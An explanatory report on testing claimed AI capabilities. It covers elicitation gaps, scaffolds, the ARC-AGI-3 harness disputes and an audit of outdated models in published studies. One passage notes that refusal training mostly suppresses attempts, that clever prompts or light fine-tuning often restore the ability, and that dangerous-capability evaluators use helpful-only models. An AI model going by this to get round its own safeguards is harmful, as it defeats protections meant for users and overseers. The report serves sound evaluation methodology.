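# Choosing between general-purpose, elicited and specialised AI systems when testing a claimed capability

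## Models, systems and the difference between failing and being unable

Capability evaluation means testing what an AI system can and cannot do. Developers do it before they release a model, and journalists do a rough version of it whenever they try out a chatbot. Suppose a reporter pastes three months of a café's sales records into a chatbot and asks how much sales tax the owner owes. The chatbot gives the wrong figure, and the next day's headline is that AI cannot do bookkeeping. The reporter saw one product give one wrong answer, but the headline is about what AI in general is unable to do. Whether the wrong answer supports the headline depends on which system the reporter tested and how much work anyone had put into making it succeed.

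A claimed capability is an ability that someone says an AI system has or lacks, stated precisely enough to test. For example, "working out the sales tax due from a quarter's records, correct to the cent" is precise enough, but "doing the books" is too vague.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence, even about that one product. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test failures to choose new training data, lists some explanations other than a missing capability: the output may vary from run to run, the question may be ambiguous, or the software that extracts the answer may misread it. The paper defines a capability as a stable pattern over a group of similar test items, so one failed item cannot establish that the capability is missing.

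### The model and the system around it

A chatbot has a trained model at its centre. The model is a very large mathematical function, and training sets the numbers inside it, called parameters. For a large language model (LLM), the input is a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a score for every token that might come next. Ordinary software, mostly hidden from the user, does everything else. It cuts the text into tokens, picks the next token from the scores, places the developer's standing instructions ahead of the user's first message, filters what goes in and out, and carries out any request to search the web or run code.

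A scaffold is the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tools and loops its steps. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls it a harness and gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". An agentic model is one that acts, observes the result and adjusts. The textbook points out that an ability missing from the bare model may appear once the harness is in place. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once they were given explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Two people who disagree about whether LLMs can play Hanabi may therefore both have run a fair test, one of the bare model and the other of the model with its harness.

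The boundary between a model and its test conditions is partly a matter of convention. One workable convention is to treat whatever stays the same in every test of a model as part of that model. The prompt is then a test condition, and so is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A scaffold that chains many model calls together in complicated ways is better regarded as creating a new system.

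Whatever the convention, readers need to know which system was tested and how. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls for the system's name and version, its architecture where the developer discloses it, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. It also calls for the test conditions, such as whether the evaluator used a consumer app or a programming interface, which settings and tools were on, and the token or query budget. The café story includes none of these details. The reporter may have used a free version that could not run code, and the accountant who writes in to complain may have used a paid one that could.

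### Four things to test

An evaluator who wants to check the claim about the books has four candidates. In order from least to most adapted to the task, they are:

1. The general-purpose model as sold. A general-purpose model is one that its developer trained for many tasks and that nobody has adapted to the one under test. The evaluator opens the product, pastes in the records and asks, as the reporter did.
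2. The same model with better prompts, tools and scaffold. The parameters stay as they were. The evaluator might ask the model to list every sale before adding, show it two worked examples, let it run code for the sums, or take five attempts and compare them.
3. The model after fine-tuning for the task. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples or rewards from a chosen task, here perhaps thousands of old tax returns with the right answers attached. The parameters change, so strictly speaking this is a different model, and whether the extra training reveals an ability or creates one is open to argument.
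4. A specialised system, meaning a model or product that someone trained or engineered for one field or task. Bookkeeping software might use a language model to read receipts, a database for current tax rates and conventional code for the arithmetic. There may be a general-purpose model inside it, or none.

The options are ordered by how much they have been adapted, not by quality. Which one to test depends on the question. The café owner can test the chatbot as sold to learn what she would get tonight, or test the bookkeeping software to learn what she could buy instead. A safety evaluator who worries that a model could break into computer networks needs to estimate the most that anyone could get the model to do.

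Elicitation is anything done after training to bring out a model's best performance on a task, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and the performance it could reach with more elicitation. If the reporter's chatbot gets four out of ten quarters right, and an engineer with a week to work on it gets the same model to nine, the gap in the reporter's test was at least five in ten. It may have been larger, since the engineer could also have missed something.

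### Competence and performance

Linguists faced the same problem with people. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability (such as a speaker's knowledge of a language), from performance, which is what the speaker actually produces on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines, starting from cases where the human answer is obvious. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Most people lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. An English speaker who hears Mandarin for the first time, however, lacks the knowledge to understand it, so rest or patience would not help.

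Psychologists separate such cases by changing the test to remove the suspected obstacle. Babies let go of their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Experimenters therefore measured how long babies looked at different objects instead. The babies looked longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, because they expected unsupported objects to fall. The same method can also give evidence that a failure reflects a lack of ability. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts are not suited to speaking English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

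Firestone describes a machine counterpart to the Nim case. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks on abstract visual puzzles. The networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The researchers ruled out visual acuity as the cause. A restrictive set of answers could not explain the failure either, since people and networks chose between the same two labels. Firestone accepts this as a deep difference between them. The finding concerns one type of network, from that period and with that training, and even so, reaching it took several rounds of ruling out other explanations.

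Researchers readily ask whether a language model that passes a test memorised the answers, but seldom ask whether something incidental caused a model to fail, according to Millière and Rathkopf (2024) in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They call this habit "auxiliary oversight" and suspect it comes from a respectable wish not to credit machines with human qualities on weak evidence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* contains a related complaint that critics have examined machine scores closely but have hardly examined the human scores beside them. Millière and Rathkopf argue from cases and do not count papers, so "seldom" is an impression. It may also be going out of date, since van Duijn and colleagues now teach students about both errors together.

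A model can fail a test even though it has the capability being tested. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A model can also fail because it is allowed too little computation before answering. It may get a problem wrong when it must reply at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. The cause can also be inside the model. Researchers who examined the inner workings of a small network trained on clock arithmetic found that it had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier were still making its results on new problems worse.

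Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, isolated one such obstacle by testing the same models in two ways. For pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", they measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it in English which sentence was better. Across six models, measuring probabilities generally did better than asking or about as well, and the two methods often disagreed. A model could have learned a grammatical pattern and still fail to report it, so Hu and Levy concluded that failures under questioning are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks an ability. Those models (versions of Flan-T5 and GPT-3) are long out of date and the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but the reasoning still applies. However, outside testers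 often cannot measure the probabilities because many commercial products do not expose them.

It is not always clear which of a test's demands are incidental to the ability being tested. One group reported that language models match or beat the average person at letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Critics shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores fall, and took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf side with the first group, because they consider a demand auxiliary when it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. But a critic can say that keeping one's place in an unfamiliar sequence is part of reasoning by analogy.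 The two sides would need to agree on what the ability is before more test results could settle the disagreement.

### What it would mean for a model to try

One objection to distinguishing what a model "knows" from what it shows is that an LLM has parameters rather than knowledge, so the distinction may not apply to it. Millière and Rathkopf answer by avoiding the word "knows". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A pocket calculator with a flat battery has competence in this sense, and we can say so without crediting it with a mind. The reply works, but it depends on limiting what counts as "ideal conditions", which could otherwise include a prompt that contains the answer.

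A simple definition of capability has this fault. Under this definition, a model can do a task if there is some set-up in which it reliably does it. Any chatbot then counts as able to do bookkeeping, because someone could put the correct total beside each set of records and tell it to repeat the number.

Philosophers have long analysed human ability with a conditional: someone can swim if she would swim were she to try. In the version for models, a model has a capability if there is some set-up in which it reliably succeeds on a range of suitable questions whenever it "tries". A chatbot asked to work out a tax bill is not trying if it copies a total out of the prompt, refuses, or mistakes the question for a request for a summary. Its answers in those cases, right or wrong, are not evidence for or against the capability.

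A system is "trying" here if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has a will or intentions. The evaluator can check this by altering the input. The total should change if the evaluator deletes a sale from the café's records, but not if they reorder the sales or reword the request. The evaluator runs many questions under several set-ups, discards the outputs that fail this check, and measures how often the rest are right.

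This analysis separates the effects of different kinds of elicitation. Worked examples in a prompt help the model attempt the intended task, while asking for intermediate steps makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries. The ability seems to survive, since a clever prompt or a little further training often brings it out again. Evaluators of dangerous abilities therefore have reason to want a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The analysis also implies, sensibly, that a product whose filter blocked every harmful output would lack the ability, while the model inside it would still have that ability.

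The check on whether a model is trying has several problems. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the evaluator has almost nothing irrelevant to vary. Two explanations can also fit the same outputs, and then only examining the model's internal workings could decide between them. A more awkward problem for a sceptic is that the check can overstate a careless model's ability. If a chatbot makes random addition errors, its totals will change when the evaluator rewords the request, so the evaluator discards those answers as non-attempts and keeps the more consistent ones. A high success rate means little if the evaluator had to discard most of the outputs to get it. Finally, a hypothetical model could be so thoroughly trained to refuse that no prompt could make it try. It might satisfy the conditional, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

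Under this analysis, inability is still much harder to show than ability. One set-up in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to establish a capability. To establish its absence, an evaluator would have to test every set-up, which is impossible, so a limited search that finds nothing provides only probabilistic evidence of inability.

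## How the wording of the claim decides which system to test

Most claims about what AI can do take one of four forms. An existence claim is that some AI system can do X. A product claim is that a particular product does X as sold. A blanket denial is that AI in general cannot do X. A ceiling claim is that nobody with a given amount of skill, time, money and access could get a particular model to do X. Safety evaluators make a ceiling claim when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

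| Claim | What to test | What a success settles | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim: some AI system can do X | The strongest candidate of any kind, often a specialised system | The claim is true | Whether some other system would succeed |
| Product claim: this product does X as sold | That product, with the settings its buyers get | The claim is true, if the success rate over many tasks meets the stated standard | Whether better prompts, tools or training would get the same model through |
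| Blanket denial: AI in general cannot do X | The strongest candidate of any kind | The claim is false | Every system and set-up that nobody tried |
| Ceiling claim: nobody with these resources could get this model to do X | That model, with the best prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning that the resources allow | The claim is false | Any method that the testers missed |

A single genuine success proves an existence claim ("some AI system can do this") and refutes a blanket denial ("no AI system can do this"), however specialised the successful system is. IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess, but its 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov still disproved the claim that a machine would never win a match against a world champion.

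Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because nobody can test every set-up of one model, as a ceiling claim would require, let alone every system, as a blanket denial would. The exception is the product claim. If a vendor advertises that its chatbot gets 95 quarters in 100 right, and a fair test on several hundred quarters finds that it gets 60 in 100 right, the claim is false, even if an engineer could have got the same model to 99.

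A specialised system's success proves nothing about a general-purpose model, because the success may depend on something the general model lacks. Partly (2026), a company that sells AI for car repair, reported in a press release that its Interpreter 3 model named the exact variant of 19 in 20 cars in the company's own test, while the best general model tested, Claude Fable 5.2, named 4 in 20. If the figures are accurate, they prove that some AI system can identify a car's exact variant. They are weak evidence about Fable's limits, though, because Partly gave the general models a vehicle identification number and the open web, whereas Interpreter draws on licensed data from more than 50 vehicle brands. Fable might have done much better with the same data.

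The inference is a little stronger when the specialised system contains the general model. Suppose an accounting firm builds its software around the reporter's chatbot model, and the software gets every quarter right. This refutes a ceiling claim about the model if the firm spent no more than the claim allows and the model does the part of the work in question. If conventional code does all the sums, the software's success is no evidence that the model can add.

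A sceptic who says that AI can't do bookkeeping may mean that the chatbots people use get it wrong too often. That is a claim about products, and an expensive specialised system that does bookkeeping well would not refute it. It is best to agree on what the claim means before the test, because afterwards each side has a reason to choose the meaning that suits the result.

### A test that preparation would spoil

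Some abilities are defined partly by how much preparation is allowed. Someone who studies for a French exam and passes hasn't shown that they could pass without studying. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is meant to test an ability of this kind, namely whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar problem the first time it encounters it.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. Depending on the game, a move is one of up to five key presses, an undo, or a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan a route to it through a series of levels that build on one another. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as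 green for "go", so that general knowledge would be little help. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen it before. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard. In this report's terms, it is an existence claim about people. A typical person does less well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

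The score measures efficiency as well as completion. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many moves as the human gets 1% for the level. Levels are weighted by their number, so the last level of a five-level game counts five times as much as the first. A model that clears the first two levels of such a game in twice the human number of moves, and then gets stuck, scores 5% for the game. A low score can therefore hide some progress, and a claim based on the score should be worded as "learns the games about as efficiently as people do" rather than "can finish them".

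### Why ARC Prize bars special scaffolds

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not designed or trained for. Its official scores therefore come from models that nobody has specially prepared for the games. ARC Prize reaches each model through a general-purpose API (an interface that lets any developer's software send requests to a model), gives it a short instruction to play the game and win, and adds no tools. Its current testing policy also rules out code execution and web search unless the published settings list them. ARC Prize wants to compare each model with a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time.

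The policy excludes two kinds of preparation, one of which is building a system with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. ARC Prize showed how little such a score means by publishing a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. The program cannot learn a game, and changing the starting position would immediately reveal this.

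The other way to prepare is to build a system for this style of game in general, either by training a model on many imitation games or by writing strategies into the scaffold. This is harder to object to, because the system may then win games its builders have never seen. ARC Prize responds that such a score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the scaffold. A win by a prepared system proves the existence claim if X is "win this game", but not if X is "work out an unfamiliar game without preparation", because the system was prepared.

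Specialised systems can compete in ARC Prize's contest for cash prizes and on its community leaderboard, where builders report their own scores and ARC Prize does not normally verify them. Even there, extra machinery has not always helped. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that one prize-winning entry had its best run with all of its extra machinery switched off. Its builder also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

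ARC Prize also had experimental grounds for the policy. It hired researchers to build scaffolds, gave them three of the public games to work with, and then ran the scaffolds on the whole public set, most of which the builders had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

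The 97.1% score refutes any ceiling claim that nobody could get Opus 4.6 to play that version of TR87 well. It also rules out the simple explanation that the zeros occurred because the model could not read the grid or send its moves in the right format. The zero on BP35 shows only that the model failed both on its own and with one particular scaffold. A different scaffold might have worked.

ARC Prize concludes that a scaffold's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. The example doesn't quite show this, because TR87 is not one of the three games that ARC Prize lists as given to the builders. If they had not seen it, the scaffold carried over very well to one new game and not at all to another. The two results do support the conclusion that success with a scaffold on one game is a poor guide to success on the next, which is enough reason to exclude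 such scores from a measure of general ability.

### The official scores, and OpenAI's objection

At the release in March 2026, the official scores on the semi-private games were 0.50% for Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok-4.20. Within the limits of ARC Prize's set-up, these scores supported the claim that none of these models, used in that way, learned the games with anything like human efficiency. They were also some evidence that no AI system can learn such games unprepared, but limited evidence, because they covered only four models. They did not support the claim that AI cannot win any of the games, because the TR87 result was in the same paper.

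The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%, but under a new instruction that explicitly invited the model to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, that would have cost about $40,000. Even the official scores are therefore not strictly comparable. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test it on these games at only one level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

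OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that Sol, which could finish a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple grid puzzles. They looked through its attempts and blamed ARC Prize's scaffold, the software that ran the model in the test. After every move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, the working it produces before its visible reply. Sol could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters.

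OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. Sol kept its reasoning from move to move, and when the record grew too long, the software summarised it instead of cutting it off, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, use both settings. OpenAI argues that the official score measured a version of Sol with a worse memory than the version its customers use.

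This is a valid objection to reading 7.8% as a product claim, but it doesn't show that Sol was the better model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI measured Sol on the public games and ARC Prize measured Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. There is also no safe way to convert scores between the two sets. ARC Prize describes the private games as significantly harder in its April paper, but describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones on its current policy page.

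ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one company so that its comparisons between models are fair. Its co-founder François Chollet then ruled out any scaffold that is custom-made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and they are available to every user of the API. He granted that this makes comparisons less equal, because companies offer different settings, but thought it tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

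Chollet's line suits product claims because it treats anything every customer can switch on as part of the product. The line will move over time, however, because a scaffold that counts as special help this year may be an ordinary product feature next year. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from outside scaffolds will end up inside the models that companies sell. It gives the earlier example of step-by-step reasoning, which people first had to ask models to do and OpenAI later built into its o1 model.

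### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the visible notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI had argued for in July.

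ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores on the semi-private games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which gives it better memory. Those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, but with both at the maximum, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%, so Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The 99.9% run also cost less than the best Standard run, at $18,817 against $26,098. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, but chance could not plausibly explain the 36-point gap between the harnesses at maximum effort.

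The 99.9% score supports the product claim that a developer who uses Astra through OpenAI's API, with memory features that OpenAI documents, gets a model that learns these games about as efficiently as people do. In the maximum-effort run, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If general memory settings are not preparation, as Chollet holds, the score also proves the existence claim that some AI system can learn such games unprepared, which refutes the blanket claim that none can. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could complete the games.

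The 62.7% figure supports a narrower claim about what Astra can do when it has only its own notes to rely on. It is mainly useful for comparing models under equal conditions. Many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

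A score of 62.7% could not have supported a claim about Astra's ceiling, because Astra scored much higher by the end of the day with no new training and no knowledge of the games. Ceiling claims also require care about the resources used. ARC Prize's policy page limits a test run to $10,000, yet every Astra run in its published table cost more than $17,000.

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code, using a more elaborate scaffold called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. The results are evidence for existence claims and against ceiling claims, but they don't support a comparison with unaided people.

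None of these scores establishes general intelligence. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached it, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real problems do not. An existence claim can be no broader than the test behind it. There is now strong support for the claim that some AI system can learn ARC-AGI-3 games as efficiently as people, but claiming that one can learn anything as efficiently as people would require other evidence.

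Claude Opus 5 may be an even starker case than Astra. Its official score is 30.16%, but Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% and completed every level with its software. TNW reports that a scaffold from the chipmaker Nvidia also got Opus 5 through every level. The Strands figure is the vendor's own, and it probably comes from the public games, since ARC Prize does not release the semi-private ones. If the figure is right, there was an elicitation gap of tens of percentage points between the official score and what a determined developer could get from a model already on sale. That would refute a ceiling claim about Opus 5 on those games. It would be weaker evidence that Opus 5 can learn unfamiliar games unprepared, because developers who have access to the public games can adjust a scaffold to suit them.

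By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and does not show which harness produced each score. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches its Provider Adapter result, not its Standard one. The same column includes Opus 5's 30.16%, which dates from before ARC Prize reported the two conditions separately.

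## Testing a general-purpose model as it is sold

Most people who test AI open ChatGPT or a rival product, type in their questions and mark the answers, without ever building a scaffold. This measures roughly what a customer gets from that product at that time. It is the right test for a claim about the product and for decisions that depend on that claim, such as whether a clinic should warn patients about a chatbot's advice. An expert's prompts or a custom scaffold would spoil the test, because the customer won't have them.

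### What "we tested the model" leaves out

Even this simple option involves several choices that change the result:

- The release date. Developers bring out new models every few months and often keep older ones on sale.
- The tier. A company usually sells several models of the same generation, from a cheap, fast one to an expensive flagship.
- Reasoning. The user or the product decides whether the model reasons before it answers, and for how long.
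- Tools. The same model may or may not have web search or a way to run code.
- The number of attempts. Answers vary from run to run.

Two medical studies set up their chatbots very differently. For *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, researchers put questions about perforated ulcers to the free versions of five chatbots in April and May 2026. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* tested advice about sunken breastbones in children, with Claude Opus 5 set to maximum reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol to "extra-high". The researchers used the companies' apps and websites to approximate how patients and carers look for information. But many parents will never change the effort setting, so the results may reflect the best answers a determined parent could get more than what a typical parent sees.

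Researchers also standardise conditions in ways that users don't. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* used a new chat for every question, with memory and personalisation switched off where possible. It asked each question once per condition and acknowledges that chance may have affected the answers. A single attempt can't show whether a chatbot gets a question wrong every time or only a third of the time.

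A product's name may not identify the model that answered. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it could pass requests that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards to a different model, Opus 4.8. Iacono also examined 40 recent studies, chosen for variety rather than at random, and found that only seven gave a dated version or something equally precise. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* shows that precise reporting is possible. It lists identifiers such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" and has separate entries for the same model at high and medium reasoning effort.

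Without such details, nobody can repeat the test, and even with them, repeating it may later become impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes tests of 15 models hosted on another organisation's servers. The tests ended on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten of the models were no longer available. The paper recommends dating every measurement and keeping the raw answers.

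### The Frontier Lag audit

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in published research trail the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT" in the title. Of the 112,303 papers this found, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the papers, and two people coded a sample to check its work. The model read only the title and abstract of most papers, because the full text was available for just 4,766.

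The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. For each paper, the comparison subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model the researchers had tested from the score of the best model on the market at the time of the test.

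The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 scorable papers. A step from one major generation to the next averages about 12 points, so the typical paper tested a model almost a generation behind. The models in papers were improving too, but more slowly than the best models, so the gap grew by 4.07 points a year, about a third of the rate at which the best models were improving.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text stated when the researchers ran the test. For the rest, the authors assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a full year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. The 180-day assumption may make the gap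 look too large, or researchers careful enough to record the date may also choose newer models. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The authors also had to guess which model was tested in papers that say only "ChatGPT". They assumed it was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model. When they assumed instead that it was the best model then available in ChatGPT, the median gap for the whole collection dropped to 2.21 points. That assumption is probably too generous, since many papers that do name their model used an older one. Leaving these papers out gave a median gap of 7.49 points. The gap stayed above zero under every assumption the authors report, so it is safe to say that the typical paper trails the frontier, but the estimate of 10.45 points is uncertain.

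Medical research shows a similar pattern on a simpler measure, the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average gap rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. It also found that models built for biomedicine made up no more than 2.6% of model mentions in any quarter, so a reader who learns from this literature that "AI" failed at a medical task is almost always learning about a general-purpose model.

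### Temporal lag, tier lag and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts, two of which are tier lag and temporal lag. Tier lag is the gap between the tested model and a better model from the same family that was already available and came out within 90 days of it. Temporal lag is the remaining gap to the frontier. Suppose the best model on the market scores 150, a company's flagship scores 140, and its budget model from the same season scores 128. If a researcher tests the budget model, the tier lag is 12 points and the temporal lag is 10. The word "temporal" is a little misleading, because a brand-new flagship that is weaker than a rival's also has a temporal lag.

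The median tier lag was 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers where a better sibling existed. It could not have been negative, because papers without a better sibling were excluded. It also depends largely on one pair of models, because 2,588 of the papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. The authors' table dates those two releases exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI's date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which is outside the 90-day window. Correcting that date cuts the median to 8.54 points. On a different capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median tier lag was zero.

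The third part is unreported configuration, meaning the settings and equipment that a paper doesn't mention. Of 1,044 papers on models that can reason before answering, 23 (2.2%) stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on. Of the 524 whose full text could be checked, 21.2% stated it there. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated in the full text whether the model had any. These figures measure only disclosure, so a paper that reports turning reasoning off counts as disclosing even though it tested a weaker set-up.

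To illustrate how such losses might add up, the paper starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It applies nine downgrades, including older models, no tools and a poorer scaffold, and multiplies together the fractions of the score that survived each one. The result is 9.9%, about an eighth of the original. Multiplication quickly makes modest losses look dramatic, since nine steps that each kept 80% of the score would leave only 13% of it.

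The calculation is an illustration, as the paper stresses, because nobody ran a model in the final, worst configuration. Three of the nine steps come from scores on the benchmark itself, but each also switches to an older model, so they don't isolate the effect of a setting. The other six are estimates from the nearest published comparisons, and the one for tools compares models from different companies. Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, which is unlikely. For example, a scaffold that exists mainly to run tools is of little use to a model without tools.

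### Conclusions about "AI"

Testing an old or cheap model is fine if the paper's conclusion is only about that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that in 52.5% of abstracts the conclusion is about AI or language models as a class, and this share has risen over time. A negative conclusion of this kind is a blanket denial, which testing a few products cannot establish. The estimate is rough, with an interval of 47.3% to 57.9%, and it treats a claim based on a dozen leading models the same as one based on a single weak model.

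A comparison of papers gave no evidence that sceptical ones get their results by testing weaker models. Papers with negative conclusions had a gap 0.29 points smaller than papers with positive ones, a difference well within the range of chance.

The audit also doesn't prove any particular finding wrong, because it didn't rerun any evaluations. A better model with better settings might have reversed a paper's conclusion or left it unchanged. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* tested models on written reports from several hospitals. It found that later models did better on average but varied a great deal, and it warns against treating a recent release date as a sign of clinical performance.

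Retesting is the only way to find out whether a newer model still has an older model's failures. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* gave three later models the exam questions that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o had failed. This is a good way to see whether a particular failure persists, but a poor way to compare overall scores, because some answers will be right on a second attempt by luck, and the test would miss any questions that the older models got right and a newer one fails.

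### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Researchers using it state the exact model version, how and when they accessed it, and why they chose that tier. The checklist also covers reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompts and the number of runs per question. The last item is whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

Under their proposal, journals would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of three core items: the model's exact version, whether reasoning was on, and a "capability frame". The frame states what kind of claim the paper makes, such as one about the best AI available or about a product in everyday use, and must match the model tested. A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, and presented the result as the state of the art would not meet this requirement.

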